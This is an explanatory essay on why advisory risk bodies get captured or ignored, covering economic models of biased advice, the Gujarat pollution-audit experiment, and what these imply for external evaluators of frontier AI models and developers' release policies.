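# Why advisory risk bodies are captured or ignored, and what that means for AI evaluators

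## What advisory risk bodies are and how they fail

An advisory risk body is a person or group that assesses a risk for a decision-maker but cannot make or block the decision. Intelligence analysts judge whether a foreign state is building a weapon, and a president decides whether to act. A bank's chief risk officer estimates what the bank could lose on its mortgages, and the chief executive decides how many to hold. The developers of the most capable AI models now have similar advisers. Evaluators inside and outside the company test a new model for dangerous abilities, and the company's leaders decide whether to release it.

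It makes sense to separate assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, because decision-makers rarely have the time or expertise to assess the risk themselves and often have a stake in the answer. Assessors understand the risk but aren't accountable for the decision's other consequences. This arrangement can fail if someone distorts the assessors' finding before it reaches the decision-makers, or if the finding reaches them intact but has no effect on the decision.

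### Capture and being ignored

An advisory body is captured when its findings shift towards what the assessed party or the decision-maker wants. This can happen through pressure, as when an official fears dismissal, or through dependence, as when the assessed party controls the assessor's budget, access or next contract. The third cause is a shared outlook. Assessors who trained and worked with the people they assess may honestly see the risk as those people do. This kind of capture is hard to detect because it doesn't require bad faith.

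An advisory risk body is ignored when the decision is the same as it would have been without its findings, whether the findings reached the decision-maker or nobody asked for them.

An assessor is captured when the finding it reports differs, in a direction somebody wants, from the one it would have reached with nothing to gain or fear. It is ignored when the decision that follows is the same as it would have been with no report. Either can happen without the other. Both are hard for outsiders to identify, because they usually see only the reported finding and the decision, and sometimes only the decision. Nobody observes the finding a disinterested assessor would have reached or the decision that would have been made without the report.

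An advisory risk body fails when no finding, however alarming, would change the decision. A single unchanged decision is not in itself a failure, because the report may have confirmed a sound plan, or the decision-maker may have read it, weighed it against other considerations and gone ahead.

Independence is the body's freedom to choose its questions, reach its findings and report them without penalty. Influence is how much its findings affect the decision. Independence does not always bring influence, though people often talk as if it does. Some bodies have both, some have only one, and some have neither. The table illustrates the four combinations with a hypothetical risk officer at a bank that holds many mortgages.

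| | Findings change the decision | Findings change nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | The officer warns that the holdings are too large. The chief executive, who had meant to buy more, sells some. | The officer gives the same warning. The chief executive buys more. |
| **Not independent** | The officer, whose bonus depends on trading profits, calls the holdings safe. A board that had doubts drops them. | The officer calls the holdings safe after the purchase has gone through. Nobody reads the memo. |

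The lower left cell is arguably the worst of the four. The board would have done better with no risk officer, because the false assurance displaced correct doubts. Independence describes how an advisory role is set up and capture describes the advice that results, so the two are not simply opposites. An officer with no protection may tell the truth and lose the job, while a panel may share the industry's view of the world even if its members have lifetime tenure.

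Arrangements that make an advisory body more independent can reduce its influence, and vice versa. A body that works at a distance from decision-makers is hard for them to pressure, but it may learn of a plan too late to affect it. If it works closely with them, it hears of plans earlier but depends on their goodwill for access.

### Four older kinds of body

A national intelligence estimate is the joint written judgement of the United States intelligence agencies on a single question, such as the state of another country's nuclear programme. The National Intelligence Council drafts it for the president and senior officials, and Congress's intelligence committees often receive it too. The Director of National Intelligence appoints the council's officers. In an estimate, the agencies say what they think is true or likely. By convention they do not recommend a policy, and they have no power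 to stop one.

An inspector general audits and investigates a government agency from within. In large US federal agencies, the president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent. The inspector general reports findings to both the agency head and Congress, which is called dual reporting. An inspector general can demand documents and publish conclusions but cannot order the agency to change anything.

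A chief risk officer is the executive who measures how much a bank could lose and proposes limits on that risk. The chief executive or the board appoints the officer, who reports to the chief executive and, at the largest US banks, also to the board's risk committee. Some risk officers can veto a single transaction, but others decide the bank's strategy and the officer's pay and tenure.

A science advisory board is a panel of outside scientists who review the evidence behind an agency's decisions. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, appoints the members of its board and receives their reports, which are public. The board can say the science behind a proposed rule is weak, but it cannot rewrite or withdraw the rule.

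In all four cases the appointment runs through the people who will receive the findings, or through their superiors.

### How an AI company decides to release a model

A deployment decision is an AI company's choice to release a model to the public or to put it to use inside the company. The leading developers take these decisions under policies they wrote themselves. At OpenAI the process runs roughly like this:

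1. Staff work out in advance how a model could cause severe harm and set capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and needs safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" opens a new route, and needs safeguards even while it is still in development.
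2. Before deployment, staff run quick tests that stand in for the dangerous ability. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has.
3. The company adds slower evidence, such as attacks on the model by human experts and tests by third parties. This is where an outside evaluation usually enters.
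4. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. It judges the remaining risk and, as OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts it, makes recommendations on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy".
5. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

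In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time, which obliged the company to strengthen its safeguards. But OpenAI's own staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, by making what the company calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence rather than relying on a test score alone. The rules can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was on its way.

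By contrast, under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's own experts draft a risk report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. A new public model that is significantly more capable than its predecessors gets a separate analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the directors, learn of these decisions afterwards. Both must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

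A risk report must get a full outside review if it covers a model able to automate AI research and its public version leaves out important information. The trust can also require an outside review of all or part of a report. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so their review can finish after the decision it concerns. Anthropic writes that it hopes to hold the outside review before the board's.

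An evaluator who shows that an Anthropic model has crossed a threshold also now mostly adds to an argument about risks and benefits, whereas the same finding would once have triggered a rule. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach a capability level before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. It kept narrower promises that depend on what competitors do, including one to delay if it holds a clear lead.

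An evaluation tied to a model's public launch can miss the company's first deployment decision, because employees can be using the model well before then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists tests during training, before deployment and after it among the commitments that developers' policies share.

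### The AI evaluators

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI model, or reviews a developer's case that the model is safe, and reports on the risk. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw finer lines. For them evaluation measures the properties of a model or a company, verification checks whether a particular claim is true, and an audit is a systematic examination that gives outsiders assurance. By their strict standard, which requires deep access to non-public information, AI auditing did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Four evaluators matter most:

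- METR, a non-profit in California, measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own, and reviews developers' own risk assessments.
- Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people who build and use them.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models before and after release, including for the help they could give to chemical, biological and cyber attacks.
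- The US centre sits within NIST, the federal standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", the subject of Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

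None of the four can block a release. The US centre works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators in general depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes money. They also found that developers have substantial control over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information.

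Evaluators also don't usually issue a verdict that a company could be seen to defy. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that the science was too young for it to certify a system as safe. It also named tight deadlines before release as a key difficulty. It estimated that light automated tests take one to two weeks, including the write-up, and that the most thorough tests can take several weeks. A developer who offers a short window therefore limits how deep the tests can go.

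At OpenAI, then, an outside evaluator advises people who are themselves advisers. Staff consider the evaluator's finding alongside their own results and report to the Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation to the leadership. A finding can be softened or left out at any of these steps without anyone overruling it. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, are one attempt to shorten this process. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire started work of this kind in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

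### What kinds of evidence there are

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether such bodies work, and they are not equally good at showing causes.

A formal model starts from assumptions about what an adviser and a decision-maker want and know, and derives how they would behave. It can show that advice goes wrong even when everyone acts sensibly, but not how often its assumptions hold. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign, for example, who pays the assessor, so any later difference in the findings must come from who pays or from chance. Many such experiments use volunteers and small sums, so their results may not hold in a bank or a ministry. A natural experiment applies the same logic to real events, such as a new law that changes the rules for some bodies but not for similar ones. The comparison is informative as long as which bodies the law covered had nothing to do with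 how they were already performing.

Correlations are weaker evidence. If banks with powerful risk officers lose less in a crisis, the officers may have restrained them, or cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. A count, such as the share of recommendations an agency accepts, measures how often something happens but doesn't explain why. A case history uses documents and testimony to trace a single decision. It can show what the decision-maker read and how they reacted, which no other kind of evidence does well, but the decision may not be typical because somebody chose it for a reason.

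The evidence on AI evaluators is mostly case histories and developers' own documents. Outside testing of AI models is only a few years old, and no developer is known to have randomly chosen which models outsiders would test.

All the evidence from real institutions has two problems of inference. The first is that people hold inquiries into failures but not into quiet successes. Suppose an agency takes 100 risky decisions, overrides a written warning in 90 of them, and ten end in disaster. An inquiry into the disasters finds an overridden warning in nine out of ten, which looks damning. But the agency also overrode warnings in 81 of the 90 decisions that ended well, which is the same rate, and nobody investigates those. The bias also makes advisory bodies look less effective than they are, because when a warning works, there is no disaster to investigate and the body that gave it gets no credit.

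The second problem is that advice can match a decision without having caused it. If an agency accepts 80 of 100 recommendations but would have done 70 of those things anyway, the advisers changed ten decisions. A body that recommends only what the agency already plans to do can have every recommendation accepted, so a completely captured body can look completely successful on this measure. The count can also miss real influence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an outside review may invest in safeguards earlier, which a tally of accepted recommendations would not include.

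A change that the decision-maker made after the finding, and had not planned before it, is better evidence of influence. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by the British and US government bodies that found safety problems, which the developers then addressed before release. Those findings probably changed the safeguards, though the developers still released the models.

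## What formal models predict about advisers who cannot decide

An adviser who knows more than the decision-maker but wants a slightly different outcome has a reason to slant the advice, so a decision-maker who is aware of this has a reason to discount it. Since the early 1980s, economists have modelled this situation by assuming that both sides reason well and pursue their own aims. Some of these models explain why decision-makers ignore accurate advice, and others explain why advisers are captured.

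### Advice that costs nothing to give

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the basic case. A sender learns a number, such as the size of a risk, and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk, meaning that no message carries a direct penalty for the sender, nobody can check it, and the sender cannot bind itself in advance to tell the truth.

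Suppose the risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The decision-maker wants a level of precaution equal to the risk, and her loss is the square of the gap between the two. The adviser wants a level equal to the risk plus a fixed amount b, which she knows, and his loss is the square of the gap between the actual level and the one he wants. He might be a safety specialist who cares more about accidents and less about delays than she does.

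Exact, honest reports cannot last in this model. If the decision-maker believed every number, an adviser with bias b who had found a risk of 0.5 would report 0.5 + b. She would learn to subtract b, he would learn to add more, and soon she would learn nothing from his numbers. A vaguer report, "low" or "high", can last because an adviser who wants to exaggerate would have to jump a whole category and may overshoot.

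Call the boundary between the two messages x. When she hears "low", she knows only that the risk lies between 0 and x, so she chooses the middle, x/2. When she hears "high", she chooses (1 + x)/2. An adviser who finds a risk of exactly x must be indifferent between the messages, otherwise the boundary would be somewhere else. He wants x + b, so x + b must lie halfway between her two actions:

x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, which gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

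With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and her two actions are 0.15 and 0.65. An adviser who has found a risk of 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from each. The decision-maker's expected squared error is the sum of the cubes of the two intervals' widths divided by 12, which is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031. With no advice she would choose 0.5, and it would be 1/12, or about 0.083. Even this crude advice therefore reduces it by over 60%.

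An adviser with a smaller bias, b, can give more precise advice. In this version of the model, the advice can be divided into N categories only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, and each category is wider than the one below it by 4b.

| Adviser's lean (b) | Most categories possible | Boundaries | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
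| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At b = 0.25 the boundary reaches zero, so "high" covers every level of risk and the advice conveys nothing. Suppose an adviser with a lean of 0.3 finds a risk of 0.9 and says so. The decision-maker knows he would have liked to give the same warning about a much smaller risk, so she chooses 0.5, as she would have if he had said nothing. His warning was accurate and honest, and nobody had captured him. He may simply care more about the harm than she does, so an institution that staffs its risk body with people who care intensely about the risk may lose the decision-maker's attention.

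The lean also makes some messages more informative than others. With b = 0.1, "low" narrows the risk to less than a third of the range, while "high" leaves more than two-thirds of it open. If the adviser instead wants less precaution than the decision-maker does, the boundary moves to 0.7 and "high" becomes the more precise message. A warning from someone who would rather have given reassurance therefore carries more information than the same warning from a known alarmist.

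Crawford and Sobel proved that under standard assumptions every equilibrium has this form, in which the adviser reports only a category. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the decision-maker does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided both settle on the equilibrium with the most categories. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, repaired a faulty step in the proof, but the theorem stands.) That condition matters because there is always an equilibrium in which the decision-maker ignores every message, so the adviser has no reason to make messages informative. A body that officials have ignored for years could be stuck in that equilibrium even if its aims are exactly the same as theirs.

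With b = 0.1, letting the adviser decide would give the decision-maker a squared error of b², or 0.01, a third of the error when she keeps the decision and takes his advice. This result counts against advisory bodies if what the adviser knows is fixed. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn, and found that advice can then beat delegation. An expert who will make the decision himself learns only which action suits him, whereas one who has to persuade somebody else may look for facts that are useful to both. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, found that when information takes effort to gather, the adviser passes on everything he learns, so his bias shows in what he chose to investigate. An outsider looking for bias in a risk body would then learn more from its list of topics than from its wording.

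Many of the pessimistic results assume that the receiver cannot check the adviser's messages and that the adviser cannot commit himself. Frechette (2017) sorts models of communication by these two features. When the receiver can verify evidence, a sender can withhold it but cannot lie, and the receiver can treat silence as a bad sign. A product team that could prove its product safe, and doesn't, gives the receiver reason to assume the worst. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the intermediate case, in which senders can lie but are discouraged by penalties after random checks or by their own dislike of lying. A test that another laboratory can repeat is close to the verifiable case, while an expert's overall impression that a system seems safe is close to cheap talk.

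### The rehire incentive

One source of an adviser's bias is the wish for more work. An assessor has an incentive to soften its findings when the assessed party decides whether to hire it again. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate this rehire incentive.

An assessor has found a serious problem at a company. If it reports the problem in full, its chance of another engagement falls by 0.4. The future work is worth 10. If it softens the report, there is a 0.1 chance that somebody later exposes it, which would cost it 30 in penalties and lost clients. Softening pays when

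(fall in the chance of re-engagement) × (value of future work) > (chance of exposure) × (loss from exposure).

Here the left side is 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the right side is 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the adviser does better by softening, even though the loss from exposure would be three times what the client is worth.

If a third party assigns assessors at random, the company's displeasure no longer affects who gets the next job, so the left side falls to zero and reporting honestly becomes the better choice for the assessor. If a lottery fills only half of the engagements and the company fills the rest, the left side is 2, which can still be low enough. Re-testing raises the right side instead. If the chance of exposure rises to 0.2, the right side becomes 6. The break-even chance is about 0.13, so if a second test always catches a softened finding, re-testing one report in 25 would be just enough to make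 honesty the better choice. In Gujarat, India, researchers tried changes of this kind on the auditors who measure factories' pollution.

Both remedies can fail in practice. A company that cannot choose its assessor may still be able to restrict the assessor's access. A re-test does not deter an assessor if the second tester depends on the same client, or if the only people who learn of the exposure would never have hired the assessor anyway. An AI evaluator also has few other leading developers to work for if one declines to renew its contract.

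### Paying a supervisor to find nothing

The person who relies on the assessor can also respond to the temptation. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988 working paper, published as a journal article in 1991) models three levels: a regulated monopoly, the agency that supervises it, and Congress. The firm's costs are inherently either high or low, and only the firm knows which. If Congress cannot tell the difference, a low-cost firm can pass for a high-cost one and keep the extra money. The agency sometimes finds proof of the firm's true costs, which it can hide but cannot forge. A low-cost firm will therefore offer the agency something in return for reporting that it found nothing.

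The firm usually offers favours rather than a bribe. Laffont and Tirole list the hope of an industry job, personal friendships, restraint in criticising the agency publicly, and support for politicians who have influence over it. These favours are inefficient, so a benefit worth one dollar to an official costs the firm more than a dollar. Collusion fails if the official's reward for reporting the proof at least matches the most the firm could offer for silence.

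Suppose the agency's silence is worth 12 to the firm, and the firm must spend 2 for each unit of benefit to the agency. The firm can then offer at most 6. Congress can reward the agency with 6 for producing proof, or it can make silence worth less to the firm. In the model, Congress pays for proof and also gives high-cost firms weaker incentives to cut costs. The weaker incentives lose some efficiency, but they make the agency harder to corrupt because they reduce the surplus a low-cost firm could make by imitating a high-cost firm.

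For risk assessment, this implies that the more a bad finding harms the assessed party, the more that party will offer, or threaten, to prevent one. A rule that cancels a product when an evaluator finds a problem makes the evaluator's findings highly influential, but also gives the company a strong incentive to change them. A company can more easily tolerate a finding that leads to two weeks of repairs.

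Laffont and Tirole also found that an interest group has more power when it benefits from Congress being uninformed. Consumers want more output and gain when Congress learns the truth, so they have no reason to pay for silence. Local residents who want less output because of the pollution gain when Congress stays uninformed, since output then falls. The residents and the firm become "objective accomplices", and their pressures add up instead of cancelling. That result depends on Congress being unable to shut the plant, but it is a reason not to assume that a second lobby will balance the first.

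In the model, Congress sets rewards that make collusion unprofitable, so nobody takes a favour. The possibility of capture still does harm through the rewards and distortions needed to prevent it. An honest record therefore doesn't rule out a strong temptation to collude.

The model assumes that the firm knows what the agency has found, that the two keep any secret bargain they make, and that Congress wants the truth and acts for the public. The last assumption does not fit many advisory bodies well. When a company's leaders commission a risk assessment of their own product, they are both the assessed party and the decision-maker, and no one above them plays the role of Congress by rewarding the assessor for bad news.

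### Formal and real authority

Unlike Crawford and Sobel's decision-maker, the superior in Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) can investigate for herself, though doing so takes effort. The paper separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A subordinate looks for a good project and recommends one. If the superior learns enough about the options, she picks her own favourite. Otherwise she approves the subordinate's, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and his proposal is at least tolerable to her. In that case he has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

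In an invented example, a superior has a 0.2 chance of informing herself and her subordinate has a 0.8 chance of finding a project to recommend. His proposal goes through when he finds a project and she is uninformed, which happens in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. If she studies harder and raises her chance to 0.5, he expects her to overrule him more often and puts in less work. With a simple cost of effort, his chance falls to 0.5 and he gets his way in 25% of cases. If his favourite project is worth 80% as much to her as her own, closer supervision lowers her expected benefit from 71% of the maximum to 70%, even before accounting for her extra effort.

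Anything that keeps the superior from informing herself gives the subordinate more real authority. Aghion and Tirole point to overload and urgency. The same can happen when several superiors share the benefit, because each may leave the studying to the others. Aghion and Tirole also note that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it.

Whether haste helps a risk body depends on who makes the proposal. If the risk body makes a recommendation, a busy decision-maker may follow it by default, as long as she thinks the body's aims are close to hers. If a product team proposes a launch and the risk body only comments, haste favours the product team, because a short deadline leaves the decision-maker no time to learn from the risk body. The tight pre-release deadlines that the UK's AI Security Institute described would favour the product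 team in this way.

The model also implies a reason for keeping advisers weak. When their aims differ widely, a subordinate withholds facts that would help his superior investigate, since she might use them to overrule him. A subordinate who has the final say has no such fear and gains from a well-informed superior. By the same logic, a company would open its files more readily to an evaluator who cannot block a release. Aghion and Tirole doubt that the second half of this result, that a subordinate with the final say never loses by sharing information, would hold in richer versions of the model. Even so, giving an evaluator the power to block a release probably makes the company less candid.

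Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out subordinates who respond to money, and it assumes that the superior prefers almost any relevant proposal to doing nothing. That assumption is often false for a dangerous product, because not releasing it may be the safe choice. Aghion and Tirole address this case in a note. If some plausible projects would harm the superior and the subordinate can supply checkable evidence, she can refuse to approve anything until he rules out the harmful ones, even if she doesn't know which project is best. A decision-maker who demands evidence of safety before a launch is using formal authority in this way.

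### Yes-men and opposed advocates

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) models a superior who will never learn the truth and so has to judge a report against her own opinion. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the set-up. A boss wants to estimate some quantity and has a rough figure of her own, and an employee can work to produce a more accurate one. If nothing more reliable will ever arrive to check his figure against, she can reward his effort only by paying him more the closer his figure is to hers.

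This works while he knows nothing about her view, because an accurate estimate is then his best guess at it. Once he has a clue to her view, he shades his report towards it. If he measured a risk at 0.7 but has gathered that she believes it is 0.3, he reports something nearer 0.3, and she takes it as confirmation. The bias comes from her need to make him work, even though neither of them meant to deceive anyone about the risk. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up performance pay and accept less effort to get honest reports, and that the urge to conform is likely to push decisions towards the top of the firm.

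*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, by Ewerhart and Schmitz, shows that this trade-off can be avoided, because a suitably designed contract can secure both effort and truth. The objection holds in theory, but few boards or ministers write such contracts with their advisers, and a chief executive's opinion of a product is seldom secret. Prendergast's simpler arrangement is therefore probably closer to how most offices work.

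An adviser can distort his recommendation even when he and the decision-maker agree on which project is best. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) model an adviser who ranks the projects as the decision-maker does but gives no weight to her option of rejecting them all. When that option is moderately attractive to her, he recommends the project that looks better on its face, even if another would suit them both better, because he fears she would otherwise reject everything. A risk body that wants some safeguard rather than none might similarly ask for the one that is easiest to defend in a meeting.

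Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) starts from the difficulty of getting one neutral person to investigate both sides of a question. It assumes that evidence is costly to find, that an investigator can hide it but not invent it, and that pay can depend only on the resulting decision. For example, a minister might be choosing whether to expand a programme, close it or leave it alone. Each side's evidence takes a separate search, which costs the investigator 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4. The minister changes the programme if there is evidence on only one side, and leaves it alone if there is evidence on both.

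A neutral investigator who is paid whenever the status quo changes earns the fee with probability 0.4 after searching one side. Searching the second side raises that only to 0.48, because finding evidence on both sides leaves the status quo in place. If each search costs 1, the fee must be 12.5 to make the second search worthwhile. If the minister instead hires two advocates, each paid only when their own side wins, searching raises each advocate's chance of a fee from zero to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so a fee of about 4.2 is enough. The minister then pays an expected total of 2 instead of 6 for the same evidence.

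*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, lets contracts also reward the information itself and reaches a similar conclusion, that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents. But an advocate has an incentive to hide evidence for the other side, so the arrangement relies on an opponent with the money and access to find it. *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games* (Lu 2017) considers advice that nobody can check. It finds that decision-makers do best to consult advisers whose biases are small as well as opposite, and that even then they do not learn everything.

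### Proving capture

Almost all of these models supply a motive for distorted advice. A motive is not proof, and Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists often treat it as such. They partly blame simplified models in which industry captures its regulators almost inevitably. They define regulatory capture as a consistent or repeated shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

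1. A definite account of the public interest, one that evidence or argument could prove wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that an industry benefits from a rule isn't enough to prove capture, since the industry may benefit by accident or because the rule serves everyone. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it grew older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it records only what one interested observer expected. The best American candidate for capture is probably the Civil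 Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, but even there Carpenter and Moss find it hard to prove that the industry intentionally brought about the policy.

Wallach objects in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that the standard is so demanding that perhaps no case meets it without controversy. That seems accurate, but it only partly weakens the case for the standard, because investigators can still use a demanding test to identify which evidence is missing. Carpenter later acknowledges in ProMarket that investigators lack agreed measures of capture.

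The test is somewhat easier to apply to an advisory body, because a second assessment by someone with no stake can serve as a benchmark for a finding about risk. Suppose an evaluator's draft calls a risk serious and the final report calls it moderate. If new test results explain the change, nobody has shown capture. If the only intervening event was a call from the client about next year's contract, and a blind second assessor also calls the risk serious, all three parts of the test are largely met.

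Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Capture is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if the public would be better off scrapping or wholly replacing it. By this definition, a risk officer who talks a board out of correct doubts with false assurances is strongly captured. An evaluator who softens the wording but still reports the dangerous results probably isn't.

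### What to test, and what the models leave out

The models are useful mainly because they point to changes that researchers can make or observe.

| Change | Predicted result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns assessors by lot, or re-tests their findings | Harsher findings | Rehire incentive |
| A body with a known lean reports against it | A larger change in the decision than when it reports as expected | Crawford and Sobel |
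| A bad finding becomes more costly to the assessed party | More pressure on the assessor, and softer findings unless its rewards rise too | Laffont and Tirole |
| The deadline shortens | Proposals pass with less scrutiny | Aghion and Tirole |
| The assessor learns the superior's view before reporting | Reports closer to that view | Prendergast |
| Two opposed investigators replace one neutral one | More evidence on both sides for the same money | Dewatripont and Tirole |

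How often a decision-maker overrules advice is a poor test of these predictions because, as Aghion and Tirole warn, subordinates censor themselves when they expect a refusal.

Most of these models also include only the parties directly involved. An assessor with a public reputation has other clients, future employers and professional colleagues to think about. In the rehire illustration, one number represents all of these concerns, the loss of 30, which could be far larger for a university laboratory than for a firm with a single customer. Reputation can also reward leniency, since an assessor may become known among companies for being easy to work with.

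In Crawford and Sobel's model, the adviser has one listener, who acts only on what the message tells her about the risk. If the report is published, journalists, investors and courts can read it too, and a decision-maker may act on it because ignoring it would look bad, even if she thinks the adviser is biased. Publication could therefore give influence to a body that she would ignore in private. But an adviser who writes for several audiences may exaggerate for some or become more cautious because of others.

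The most difficult case these models omit is sincere shared belief. Their advisers may shade the truth, hide it or fail to look for it, but they do not honestly misread what they find because of where they trained. Carpenter and Moss do consider officials who come to think like the industry they regulate, but they count this as capture only if firms deliberately cultivated that outlook to benefit themselves at the public's expense. If the outlook arose without such a plan, no one is to blame, and better incentives don't help. When every assessor in the pool makes the same honest mistake, choosing one by lot doesn't change the result, and a re-test by another member of the pool will confirm it.

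## Experiments on who chooses and pays the assessor

If assessors are lenient because they want to be rehired, their findings should become harsher when somebody else hires them. The best test of that prediction comes from factories in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid the auditors, then sent other engineers to measure the pollution again (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

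### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996 the state of Gujarat required many of its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and filed a report with the state regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false readings. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the sample, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

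The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new scheme with four parts:

1. The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that firm.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
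4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges re-measured a sample of those plants too, which gave a benchmark for the old system. The table shows how many soot and dust readings fell just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

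| | Auditors reported | Colleges measured |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose their auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new scheme | 39% | 14% |

At the plants that chose their auditor, the colleges found 59% of these readings above the limit, while the auditors had reported only 7% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new scheme cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the gap in the table's second row shows.

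In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore cannot explain the change.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new scheme had cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants outside it. Most of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely moved. The estimate also depends on a few very high readings at plants outside the scheme, and it fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

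The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where readings were up to one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore seem to have had influence mainly where the regulator was known to act on them.

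The experiment tested the four parts of the scheme in combination, and its sample was too small to test each one separately, but there are two clues about their individual effects. Reported pollution at plants in the scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, just as pay for accuracy began. This compares different years, though, so something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at plants outside the scheme after the colleges had re-measured one of their clients in that group.

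Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the reform to depend on each other. An auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If re-checks are the only change, auditors who want to be rehired still benefit from a reputation for leniency. A government that adopted only the lottery could not count on the 80% fall. The trial also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

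### Bias without dishonesty

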